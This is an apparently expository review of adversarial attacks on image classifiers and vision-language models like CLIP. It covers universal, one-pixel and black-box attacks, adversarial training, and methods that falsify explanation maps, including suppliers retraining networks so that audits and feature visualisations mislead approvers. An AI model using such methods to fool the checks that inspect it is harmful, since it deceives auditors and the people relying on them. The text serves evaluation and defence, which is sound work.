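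### One change for many images, a single pixel, a slight rotation

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that works on nearly any picture. They went through a set of training images, and whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest further change that did, keeping the total within a limit of 10/255. The resulting perturbation changed VGG-19's label for 77.8% of new images (VGG-19 is another ImageNet network). An attacker could therefore compute the pattern in advance and add it to every image the system receives. Printed adversarial patches also rely on one pattern working across many images.

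Sparse attacks limit how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Su, Vargas and Sakurai changed only one pixel per image. They chose the change with an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most promising candidates and needs no gradients. The attack moved about 68% of CIFAR-10 test images into at least one wrong class, but only about 16% of ImageNet images on AlexNet. One pixel is 1/1,024 of a CIFAR-10 image and about 1/50,000 of an image 224 pixels on a side.

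Spatial attacks rotate or shift an image instead of altering its colours. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, first released in 2017, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image's width. Choosing the worst combination for each image lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from about 76% to 31%. The researchers searched a grid of angles and shifts because following the gradient did not reliably find these combinations.

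The usual norms do not sensibly limit rotations and shifts. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at a sharp edge, a change far above the usual limit of 8/255. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Position* that guarantees based on these norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. This gap may matter more for safety than faint perturbations do, since a badly mounted camera can rotate an image without any attacker.

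### Attacks without the model's internals

An attacker who can only submit images can still estimate a gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did so in *ZOO* by changing a pixel value slightly in both directions and comparing the resulting scores. Doing this for every value in a 224-by-224 colour image would take 301,056 queries per gradient, so practical attacks sample random directions and accept a rougher estimate. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The classifier predicted the wrong class they had chosen in 99.2% of attempts, with a median of 11,550 queries. Later methods need far fewer queries.

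Limiting queries or flagging long runs of near-identical images can slow an attacker who relies on querying the model repeatedly. Neither measure protects against a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the image on another model and submits it once.

Mądry and colleagues measured how much keeping a network's weights secret protects it. Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly when the attacker used the network's own gradients for seven steps. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker instead used an independently trained copy with the same design and defensive training, and 86.0% when the copy had only ordinary training. Without any attack, it was 87.3%. Secrecy therefore raised accuracy by 36 percentage points against an attacker who didn't know the training method, but by only 14 against one who did. An approver who counts secrecy as a protection needs to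 ask how much of the training method is public.

### Defences that failed under attacks designed for them

Defensive distillation blocked existing attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. It made the class probabilities so extreme that their gradients rounded to zero, so attacks could not use them to work out how to change the image. Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner avoided it by using the scores before the softmax step.

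Gradient masking can make a vulnerable model look robust. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Most tiny changes then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. But raising a value from 100 to 108 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112, which doubles the perturbation that reaches the network. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient can exploit such changes.

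Many published defences had flaws of this kind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. By 2020, researchers knew that a defence should be tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 more, although several of the developers had tried such attacks on their own defences.

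Some reported results should have raised suspicion immediately. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that models trained on FGSM examples withstood white-box attacks better than black-box ones. More knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, so the white-box attacks must not have made full use of the attacker's knowledge of the model. Mądry and colleagues cite a reported accuracy of 70% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.7 of its range. Changes of half the range are enough to turn every image into the same grey rectangle, at which point no classifier can do better than guess.

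Designing an attack takes expert time, and two experts may reach different results. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, automated part of this work. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and one only queries the model, so it still works when gradients are masked. Croce and colleagues note that, in a large study, AutoAttack produced lower robust accuracy figures than the original publications in almost every case.

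RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, but also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. Otherwise, developers could tune their defences to AutoAttack without making their models more robust. A good AutoAttack result is a reasonable minimum for approval. Defences that add unusual components, such as random noise or a separate detector, also need testing with an adaptive attack.

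### Adversarial training

The defence that has survived best is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples made during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for the current weights, and the developer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this loss low on average. The training program runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images with their true labels. If the inner maximum were exact and the network smooth, a classical theorem would guarantee that these updates move the weights in a direction that reduces the loss under attack. Neither condition holds for real networks,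 but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

The success of adversarial training depends on the attack used to generate the training images. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on an equal mixture of ordinary images and FGSM examples. This reduced its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, although it still assigned an average probability of 81.4% to its wrong answers. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM at larger perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD. FGSM takes a single step, which produces such a narrow range of images that a network can learn to recognise them without becoming robust in general.

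On CIFAR-10, a wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training with PGD at 8/255, it classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% of images altered by the strongest attack tested. Adversarial training can also require a larger network, because separating whole neighbourhoods of images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task assigned every image to the same class after adversarial training.

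### The limits of scale, and a comparison with people

In 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far larger models and more data could raise the CIFAR-10 figure. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted the loss with a formula that, for training images of perfect quality, reduces to

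$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The exponents are positive, so the first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The constant $E$ remains however much anyone spends.

They used the formula to choose better combinations of model and dataset size. Their best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, then a record, and 93.68% on unaltered images. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This estimate assumes current training methods and extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which together used a little over $10^{22}$ operations. Still, it suggests that scale alone is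 unlikely to solve the problem soon.

To find out what the remaining 10% consists of, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the altered images with an average accuracy of about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the originals. If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

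Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class, so the alteration may have made a horse, for example, look like something else. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

So part of the gap between robust accuracy and 100% comes from flaws in the test. But the comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because it involved only three colleagues and the attack targeted the network, not them. An attack computed against the human visual system might do much more damage, but nobody can run one. The invalid images also come from attacks on an unusually robust model at 8/255, so they don't explain why ordinary models fail. Those models change their predictions even when the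 image looks the same to people.

### Current figures and the cost in accuracy

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. One of the four benchmarks, CIFAR-100, uses the same small image format as CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points, for models with a published ordinary counterpart of exactly the same design.

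| Benchmark and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images | Average loss from robust training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 |

The loss looks more serious as a count of errors. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is right 99.5% of the time, so it makes 5 errors per thousand images, while the most robust model makes 64. Part of the difference comes from the models' designs rather than adversarial training, but an operator choosing between them would face all of it. If attacks are rare and ordinary errors are dangerous, the robust model could be less safe.

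The newest model in these rankings dates from 2024, and the ImageNet rankings have fallen behind the literature. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on about a billion captioned web images and reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. To reduce the computation needed, they trained mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reported 71.54% under AutoAttack with the help of artificial images. The standard ImageNet test uses 5,000 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, so the half-point difference between these results does not establish which method is better.

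*Rethinking RobustBench*, by Pan, Tang and colleagues, investigates whether artificial training images resemble the test images so closely that they inflate robustness scores. If they do, a model would be less robust on images from other sources than on the test images. An approver can check this directly by repeating the attack on images from the intended use.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

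Most early experiments used convolutional networks. Vision transformers were just as vulnerable after ordinary training and benefited at least as much from adversarial training. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), the Swin-B transformer reached 38.61% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255. Two years later, Wang and colleagues reached nearly twice that accuracy with a much larger model and far more training images.

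A vision-language model can classify images without training on the specific classes. CLIP, the best-known example, converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers and picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Given one caption per class, it can sort photographs of almost anything, which appeals to users who have few labelled images.

Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images did not make CLIP robust. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, tested OpenAI's version on ImageNet with adversarial perturbations of 4/255, and its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 0%. The same happened on five other image datasets. Earlier defences briefly applied adversarial training on ImageNet to an already trained CLIP, which raised robust accuracy there to between 17.4% and 42.5%. However, the most robust of these models was less accurate on unfamiliar images.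 On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong, it classified only 19.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 77.5% for the original CLIP.

Wang and colleagues instead trained with adversarial examples from the start, on a web-scale collection of captioned images. Their model, ΔCLIP, correctly classifies 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and 60.0% under attack. It is larger than the models it is compared with and learned from different data, so its gain over them does not all come from the training method. On ImageNet-A, it classifies 46.1% of pictures correctly without an attack and 21.6% with one.

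When Wang and colleagues attacked a robust model that answers questions about pictures, written words appeared in the perturbations. Words in a picture can mislead such models. The result resembles Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images. If a model no longer reacts to faint patterns, an attack can only succeed by adding something visible to the image.

A robust model may not classify images as people do, even if changing its prediction takes a visible perturbation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines four robust ImageNet models of different designs, two of them among the strongest in the RobustBench ranking, and 17 others from that ranking. All had been subjected to attacks at 4/255. The paper concludes that this kind of robustness does not guarantee human-like categories, so a high robustness score should not be taken as evidence that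 a model understands its subject.

Some recent studies use "adversarial robustness" more loosely. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Robustness grew with the logarithm of dataset size and model size, so each tenfold increase in either brought a similar gain. But the tests used random perturbations, masks, pasted objects, ordinary image corruption and changes of style. Unlike the attack on CLIP, none of these searches for the worst case. A supplier could therefore truthfully cite such a result for a model that fails on every image under PGD.

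### What robust accuracy measures

A reported robust accuracy of 71% is only an upper bound. It means that attacks within the budget succeed on at least 29% of the test images, and attacks not yet tried might succeed on more.

The figure also applies to only one budget. The accuracy of a robust transformer in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) fell steadily as the budget grew, and was close to zero at 16/255. Protection may not extend to other norms either. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), CIFAR-10 networks trained against PGD with a limit on the sum of all changes resisted that attack but not other attacks. Scale seems to help. Wang and colleagues' billion-weight transformer, trained only with a limit on the change to each pixel value, beat comparable earlier models by about 14 points under an ℓ2 budget and 13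 under a limit on the summed changes.

Results from one dataset may not carry over to another. At the same perturbation budget, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy ranges from 81.5% on drawings and other renditions of familiar classes to 21.6% on ImageNet-A. Neither figure predicts how well a classifier would do on infrared images of vehicles, because the classes, the sensor and the visible effect of a given perturbation all differ.

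The attacker in these experiments controls every pixel exactly. Someone who can modify scans in a hospital's archive has nearly this much control, so the laboratory results are directly relevant to that threat. An attacker standing beside a road lacks this control, but also has no reason to keep the changes within the experiments' perturbation budget.

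## Experiments that alter the explanation and leave the prediction alone

Someone who can edit a hospital's archived scans could change a classifier's explanation map without changing its diagnosis, drawing the radiologist's attention to the wrong part of the image. Software that monitors predictions would not detect this. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) were the first to attack explanation maps, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*.

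### Changing a map as much as possible

For an image $x$ with explanation map $I(x)$, Ghorbani and colleagues look for the perturbation $\delta$ that changes the map most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{such that the predicted class stays the same}$$

The function $D$ measures the difference between two maps. One version of the attack reduces the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and another moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can. Neither version specifies what the new map should look like.

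The researchers attacked SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier, using 512 images that it had classified correctly. They tested gradient maps and two related methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images running from a neutral reference picture to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two pictures. DeepLIFT compares how strongly each unit responds to the real picture and to the reference, and traces the differences back to the pixels. Both attacks changed the maps far more than random noise of the same size did, though integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

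Random noise alone changed the details of the explanation map. When it moved every pixel value by 8 steps out of 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The map kept its overall shape under noise, whereas the deliberate attacks moved the highlighted area.

Ghorbani and colleagues also steered some explanation maps towards a chosen region. In one example, a perturbation of 8/255 moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. They give no average results for this targeted attack, because each image needs its own target region.

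### Making a map match a chosen target

Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the map of one picture look like any other map they chose. Their attack minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the altered one, $h$ the explanation map, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. The first part is small when the new map matches the target. The second is small when the network's output has hardly changed, for every class and not just the winning one. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two.

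Minimising the first part requires the gradient of the map. For a gradient map, this is the second derivative of the network, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. The researchers therefore computed the perturbation on a copy of the network with smooth softplus units, then tested it on the original. Ghorbani and colleagues used the same approach.

The experiments covered six explanation methods: the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution. LRP divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn, from the output back to the pixels. Pattern attribution back-propagates through weights rescaled by patterns learned from data.

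For each method, the researchers ran the attack on 100 random ImageNet images with the VGG-16 classifier. In these runs, each target map came from a second random image, so a photograph of a dog might end up with the map of a cat. The classification never changed, and the class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001 in total. By all three similarity measures, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered images closely resembled the originals. The attack also worked on three other network designs and on CIFAR-10. Another target was a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated", so the target need not come from a real object.

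The objective contains no perturbation budget. Dombrowski and colleagues checked afterwards that the changes were hard to see, but their results do not give a success rate at 8/255 or any other fixed limit.

### An attacker who sees only the outputs

Both of these attacks need the network's gradients. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) replaced the gradients with an evolutionary search. Their program, AttaXAI, submits many slightly different versions of a picture, scores each by the same two criteria, and moves towards the versions that score best.

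The researchers tested five explanation methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with two networks for each dataset. They used 100 pairs of pictures for each combination of dataset and network, and up to 50,000 queries per attack. The predicted class stayed the same throughout.

It is harder to judge how well the maps matched. On VGG-16 with ImageNet, going from 10,000 to 50,000 queries reduced the mean squared error between map and target by about a third, to $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$, while the measured change to the picture more than tripled. Whether the remaining error is small depends on the scale of the maps. If the values in each map add up to one, as they do in Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, the typical error is about 0.00003, which is larger than the average pixel value of about 0.00002. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues describe the maps in their published examples as essentially identical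 to the targets, but they note that a smaller error does not always make an attack more convincing.

Guided backpropagation was the hardest method to manipulate in three of the four settings, but this is not a reason to prefer it. Its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones, and a map that depends little on the network is hard for an attacker to change.

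AttaXAI also needs the system to return a map and the class probabilities with every query. An operator can block this attack by showing maps only to authorised staff, unless the attacker has a copy of the model.

### Maps from vision-language models

CLIP and similar models can produce explanation maps without gradients. CLIP computes a list of numbers for the whole picture and another for each square patch. Comparing each patch's list with the one for a caption such as "bench" gives a coarse map of where the bench seems to be.

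In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attack these maps with a method called X-Shift. It perturbs the picture so that the patches match a different caption, such as "ground", while the whole picture still matches "bench". The attack uses the model's gradients, so it is white-box in the usual sense, although they call it grey-box.

The experiments tested three versions of CLIP on three collections of photographs and measured how much the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack overlapped. Intersection over union divides the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. A value of 0.5 means that two thirds of the top patches stayed the same.

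| Photographs | Overlap after the attack |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 |

The attack replaced roughly a third of the top patches on ImageNet and about 7 to 16% on Flickr30k. Perturbations made on one version of CLIP also changed the maps of the other versions, but usually by less.

Babadi and Karimipour report that X-Shift changed no caption's probability by more than 0.004, and they treat this as evidence that the prediction was stable. But in their comparison with ordinary attacks, those attacks flipped predictions without changing any probability by more than 0.0061, and in one case by more than 0.0014. A small change in probability therefore doesn't show that a prediction held. Checking the label directly gives better evidence, and X-Shift did preserve the label in both cases in that comparison, with a budget of 4/255.

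The researchers also removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. Without its main map-changing term, the overlap was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. A lower overlap means a larger change, so the maps changed more without that term, although the paper describes this change as minimal. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that small perturbations disturb CLIP's maps, but weaker evidence that an attacker can control which parts of an image the maps highlight.

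### When the supplier alters the model

An approver usually examines a model that someone else trained. A supplier who wants the explanations to look acceptable can alter the network's weights once and affect the explanation map for every later image, without changing the images themselves.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, did this by giving trained networks some further training with two aims: to keep classifying correctly and to produce misleading maps. One variant made the maps highlight the border of every picture, whatever it contained. The results for Grad-CAM, on ImageNet, were:

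| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps successfully changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

The last column covers 10,000 validation images that were not used in the further training. A map counts as changed if it came within a threshold the researchers chose. An approver who doesn't know the original accuracy would have no reason to suspect the new figure.

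A more ambitious variant tried to swap the maps of two classes. The test pictures combined elephants and fire engines, and the map for "elephant" was supposed to highlight the fire engine, while the map for "fire engine" highlighted the elephant. This worked for about 95% of 200 test pictures when the researchers trained VGG19 to falsify LRP maps, but it almost never worked on DenseNet121 with either LRP or Grad-CAM.

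Heo and colleagues also tested whether the further training had changed which parts of an image the network used. They took one manipulated DenseNet121 and perturbed its input images region by region, starting with the regions that an explanation map ranked highest. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. Following the original network's map lowered both networks' scores equally quickly, so the manipulated network still relied on much the same regions. Following the manipulated network's own map lowered its score more slowly than perturbing regions in random order.

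Heo and colleagues report an experiment suggesting that a regulator could detect this kind of manipulation, at least in that network, by comparing a map with a random order. This requires only the model that the supplier delivers, although they argue that a regulator would need the original model or the training data. Adding noise to the weights did not expose the manipulation. The manipulation also worked on an adversarially trained network without reducing its accuracy under PGD, so high robust accuracy does not rule it out.

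### Why accuracy tests cannot rule this out

Models can be equally accurate on real data and still differ greatly in other ways. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by gender, income and tax paid. The weights are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so the gradient shows that gender dominates. If tax is always exactly 0.4 times income, then 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing anyone's score. Adding 1,000 times this quantity changes the weights to 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, and the gradient now suggests that only the financial information matters.

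Pictures have similar regularities, since neighbouring pixels tend to go together and most combinations of pixel values never occur. Anders and colleagues assume that real pictures vary in only $d$ independent ways, although each consists of $D$ numbers. They prove that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that gives identical outputs on all real data and whose gradient map $h$ satisfies

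$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_i(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

when every entry is scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The supplier can't choose the gradient along the $d$ directions in which real pictures vary, because that would change the outputs, but is free to choose it in all the others. For a picture of 150,528 values that varied in 1,500 ways, the bound would be about 0.01.

The theorem proves only that such a classifier exists. To find approximate ones, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 to produce explanation maps resembling a target image of the number 42. The resulting maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network falsified the maps from three gradient-based methods.

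The loan example also suggests that an approver may catch a crude version of the trick by testing slightly unrealistic inputs. With a weight of −1,000, an error of 0.01 in the recorded tax changes the score by 10, which tests on clean data would not reveal.

Anders and colleagues propose a more systematic defence, which removes from the explanation map every direction in which real pictures do not vary. The original and manipulated networks then produced similar maps, and training a network to falsify the corrected maps was much less successful. The defence first requires estimating the directions in which real pictures do vary, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10. The researchers call this step expensive and challenging for ImageNet.

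### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Engineers sometimes inspect a network without choosing a particular input. In feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and adjusts it until one unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. The resulting image is supposed to show what the unit detects, such as feathers.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that defeat this method. Their first design adds a small detector that distinguishes photographs from synthetic patterns with 99.49% accuracy. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs still does so, but it behaves like a different unit when given synthetic patterns, so its visualisation shows a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. Replacing every visualisation in the last layer of an ImageNet network lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their second design, which needs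 no detector, adds units that are inactive for ordinary photographs and respond only to the much stronger signals that visualisation produces. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly identical visualisations, with no change in the network's accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues say that a supplier may rarely have a plausible reason to do this, and present the networks mainly as proof that it is possible. Both designs add components, which an approver inspecting the network's structure might find. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a method that instead adjusts the existing network, changing its behaviour only near the noise from which the visualisation starts. The manipulation worked better in networks with more parameters.

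Geirhos and colleagues also found that, in ordinary networks, visualisations and photographs mostly activate different paths. There is therefore reason to doubt this method even when the supplier is honest.

### Maps that mislead with no attacker present

Some explanation maps are unreliable even when nobody has tampered with the picture or the model. Adebayo and colleagues used randomisation tests, including tests on networks trained on random labels, to find maps that stay the same when they should change. Attacks expose the opposite fault, in which a map changes when it should not. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests, but Heo and colleagues still falsified its maps, so an approver needs evidence about both faults.

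Kindermans and colleagues devised another test, described by Dombrowski and colleagues, that adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it. Suppose a model multiplies a pixel value of 0.1 by a weight of 2. The gradient is 2, and the pixel's importance, measured as the gradient multiplied by the input, is 0.2. If a different file format stores the same pixel as 1.1, the engineer subtracts 2 from the model's score to compensate. The output and the gradient are unchanged, but the pixel's measured importance is now 2.2, eleven times as high, because the file format changed.

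A supplier should specify how the software prepares images and which reference image, if any, the explanation method uses. Otherwise, two teams could get different explanation maps from equivalent systems.

### How well the replies hold

Among the defences, the smoothed copy of the network that Dombrowski and colleagues proposed has the best experimental support. When they used it to explain pictures they had already attacked, it restored the original explanations. They then attacked the smoothed network's explanation maps directly, which is the fairer test. The new maps resembled their targets less than before, even though the changes to the pictures were as large or larger. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it needs 10 to 50 noisy copies of each picture, while the smoothed network needs only a single pass.

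Smoothing also makes it harder for a dishonest supplier to falsify explanations. When Heo and colleagues tried to falsify SmoothGrad maps on VGG19, they had to sacrifice about 10% of the network's top-five accuracy (the share of pictures for which the right class is among its five best guesses), a loss large enough that it would be difficult to hide.

These results show greater resistance, but only a proof could set a limit on what a better attack could do. Smoothing may also make the explanations less faithful. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that heavily smoothed gradient maps start to resemble those from guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Given how guided backpropagation behaved with random weights, an approver should ask for the randomisation tests to be repeated on the smoothed maps.

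Another defence averages the maps from several methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment by Rieger and Hansen in which an attack falsified a guided backpropagation map, while the average of three other methods' maps stayed closer to the original. The defence worked because the attack targeted only one method. Many earlier defences of predictions failed once attackers designed attacks against them, so averaging deserves the same suspicion until it has withstood an attack on the average itself. Averaging gives less protection against a supplier, since Anders and colleagues falsified the maps of three methods with one network.

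Ghorbani and colleagues note that their results need not mean the maps failed. The maps before and after a perturbation can both be correct, as in the toy model with two pixels. On this view, the fault lies in the network, whose gradient changes direction quickly as the input changes.

The objection is right about the gradient, but a radiologist wants to know whether the network relied on the shadow in the lung. When a picture of a dog keeps all its class probabilities but gets the map of a cat, the new map is little help with that kind of question, even if every number in it is accurate. In Heo and colleagues' experiment, the manipulated network's Grad-CAM map was computed correctly, but disturbing the regions it highlighted affected the network's output less than disturbing random ones.

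### What the experiments leave out

As with the digital attacks on predictions, none of these experiments involved printing the altered picture, photographing it or changing the viewing angle. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may be lost when the picture is photographed. A physical test must first measure how much the map varies without an attack, because the noise results suggest that ordinary noise can change which pixels the map ranks as most important.

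The test images are also mostly everyday photographs from public benchmarks, so the success rates may not hold for medical or infrared images. Babadi and Karimipour use a chest X-ray to motivate their work, but they ran their tests on photographs.

More importantly, the experiments measure distances between maps and do not test whether anybody draws a wrong conclusion. An attack that moves the highlighted area from a lung to the edge of the film gets an excellent score, but a radiologist might reject the map. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked only pictures that the network had classified correctly, so the likely harm then is that the reader doubts a correct answer or loses time checking it. Baniecki and Biecek describe one study of readers, by Schneider and colleagues, in which 140 online participants gave 3,500 judgements on whether a model had classified film reviews correctly. Manipulated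 explanations deceived many of the participants, but the explanations were of text classifications, and the participants were not specialists reading images from their own field.

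## Experiments in which one perturbation misleads both classifier and explanation

An ordinary attack aims only to change the prediction, and any change to the explanation map is a side effect. Researchers have therefore hoped to detect attacked images by their odd maps, such as one that highlights empty sky in a picture labelled "truck". *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to expect such maps. The attacker keeps the altered picture close to the original but does nothing to keep the two maps close. Also, the pixels that matter most should lie mainly on the object when a classifier is right, but they need not when it is wrong. In a test with three attacks, erasing the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients made about a third of the attacks fail, so the gradient does seem to help locate pixels that an attack relies on.

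An attacker who knows about the map can aim at it too, and then neither reason is safe.

### The ADV² attack

Zhang and colleagues developed an attack called ADV² to test this hope. It looks for a picture $x$, close to the original $x_\circ$, that solves

$$\min_{x}\ \ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x),\, c_t\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big(g(x),\, m_t\big) \quad \text{such that } \|x - x_\circ\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

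$f$ is the classifier, $c_t$ the class the attacker wants, $g$ the explainer (the program that produces the map) and $m_t$ the map the attacker wants. The first term is small when the classifier is confident of $c_t$. The second is the squared difference between the explainer's map and $m_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the main experiments, $m_t$ was the map for the unaltered picture, so a successful attack changes the classifier's answer while keeping the explanation similar to the original.

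For each of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, the researchers drew 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifier had labelled correctly and picked a random wrong class for each image. They paired each classifier with four explainers, one from each family: the plain gradient, class activation mapping (CAM), a masking method and a trained explainer. ADV² made the classifier output the chosen class for 96 to 100% of the images, depending on the pairing. PGD, which targets only the classifier, succeeded on all of them, so controlling the explanation map as well lowered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points.

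To compare maps, the researchers marked the highlighted pixels in each and computed their intersection over union, as Babadi and Karimipour did for CLIP. These are the published averages for two of the explainers:

| Explainer | Overlap with the original map after PGD | After ADV² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking method | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Trained explainer | 0.29 | 0.93 |

If both maps highlight the same number of pixels, an overlap of 0.21 means that about a third of the highlighted pixels stayed the same, and 0.65 means that nearly four fifths did. Zhang and colleagues call a map plausible if its overlap is above 0.5. They borrowed this threshold from object detection, where researchers use it to judge whether a predicted box matches its object. It is not based on what a person looking at a map would accept. The ADV² average was above 0.5 for all four explainers, though gradient maps were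 the hardest to preserve.

ADV² also worked when it warped the image slightly instead of altering pixel values, though it was less effective against the masking method than against the other explainers.

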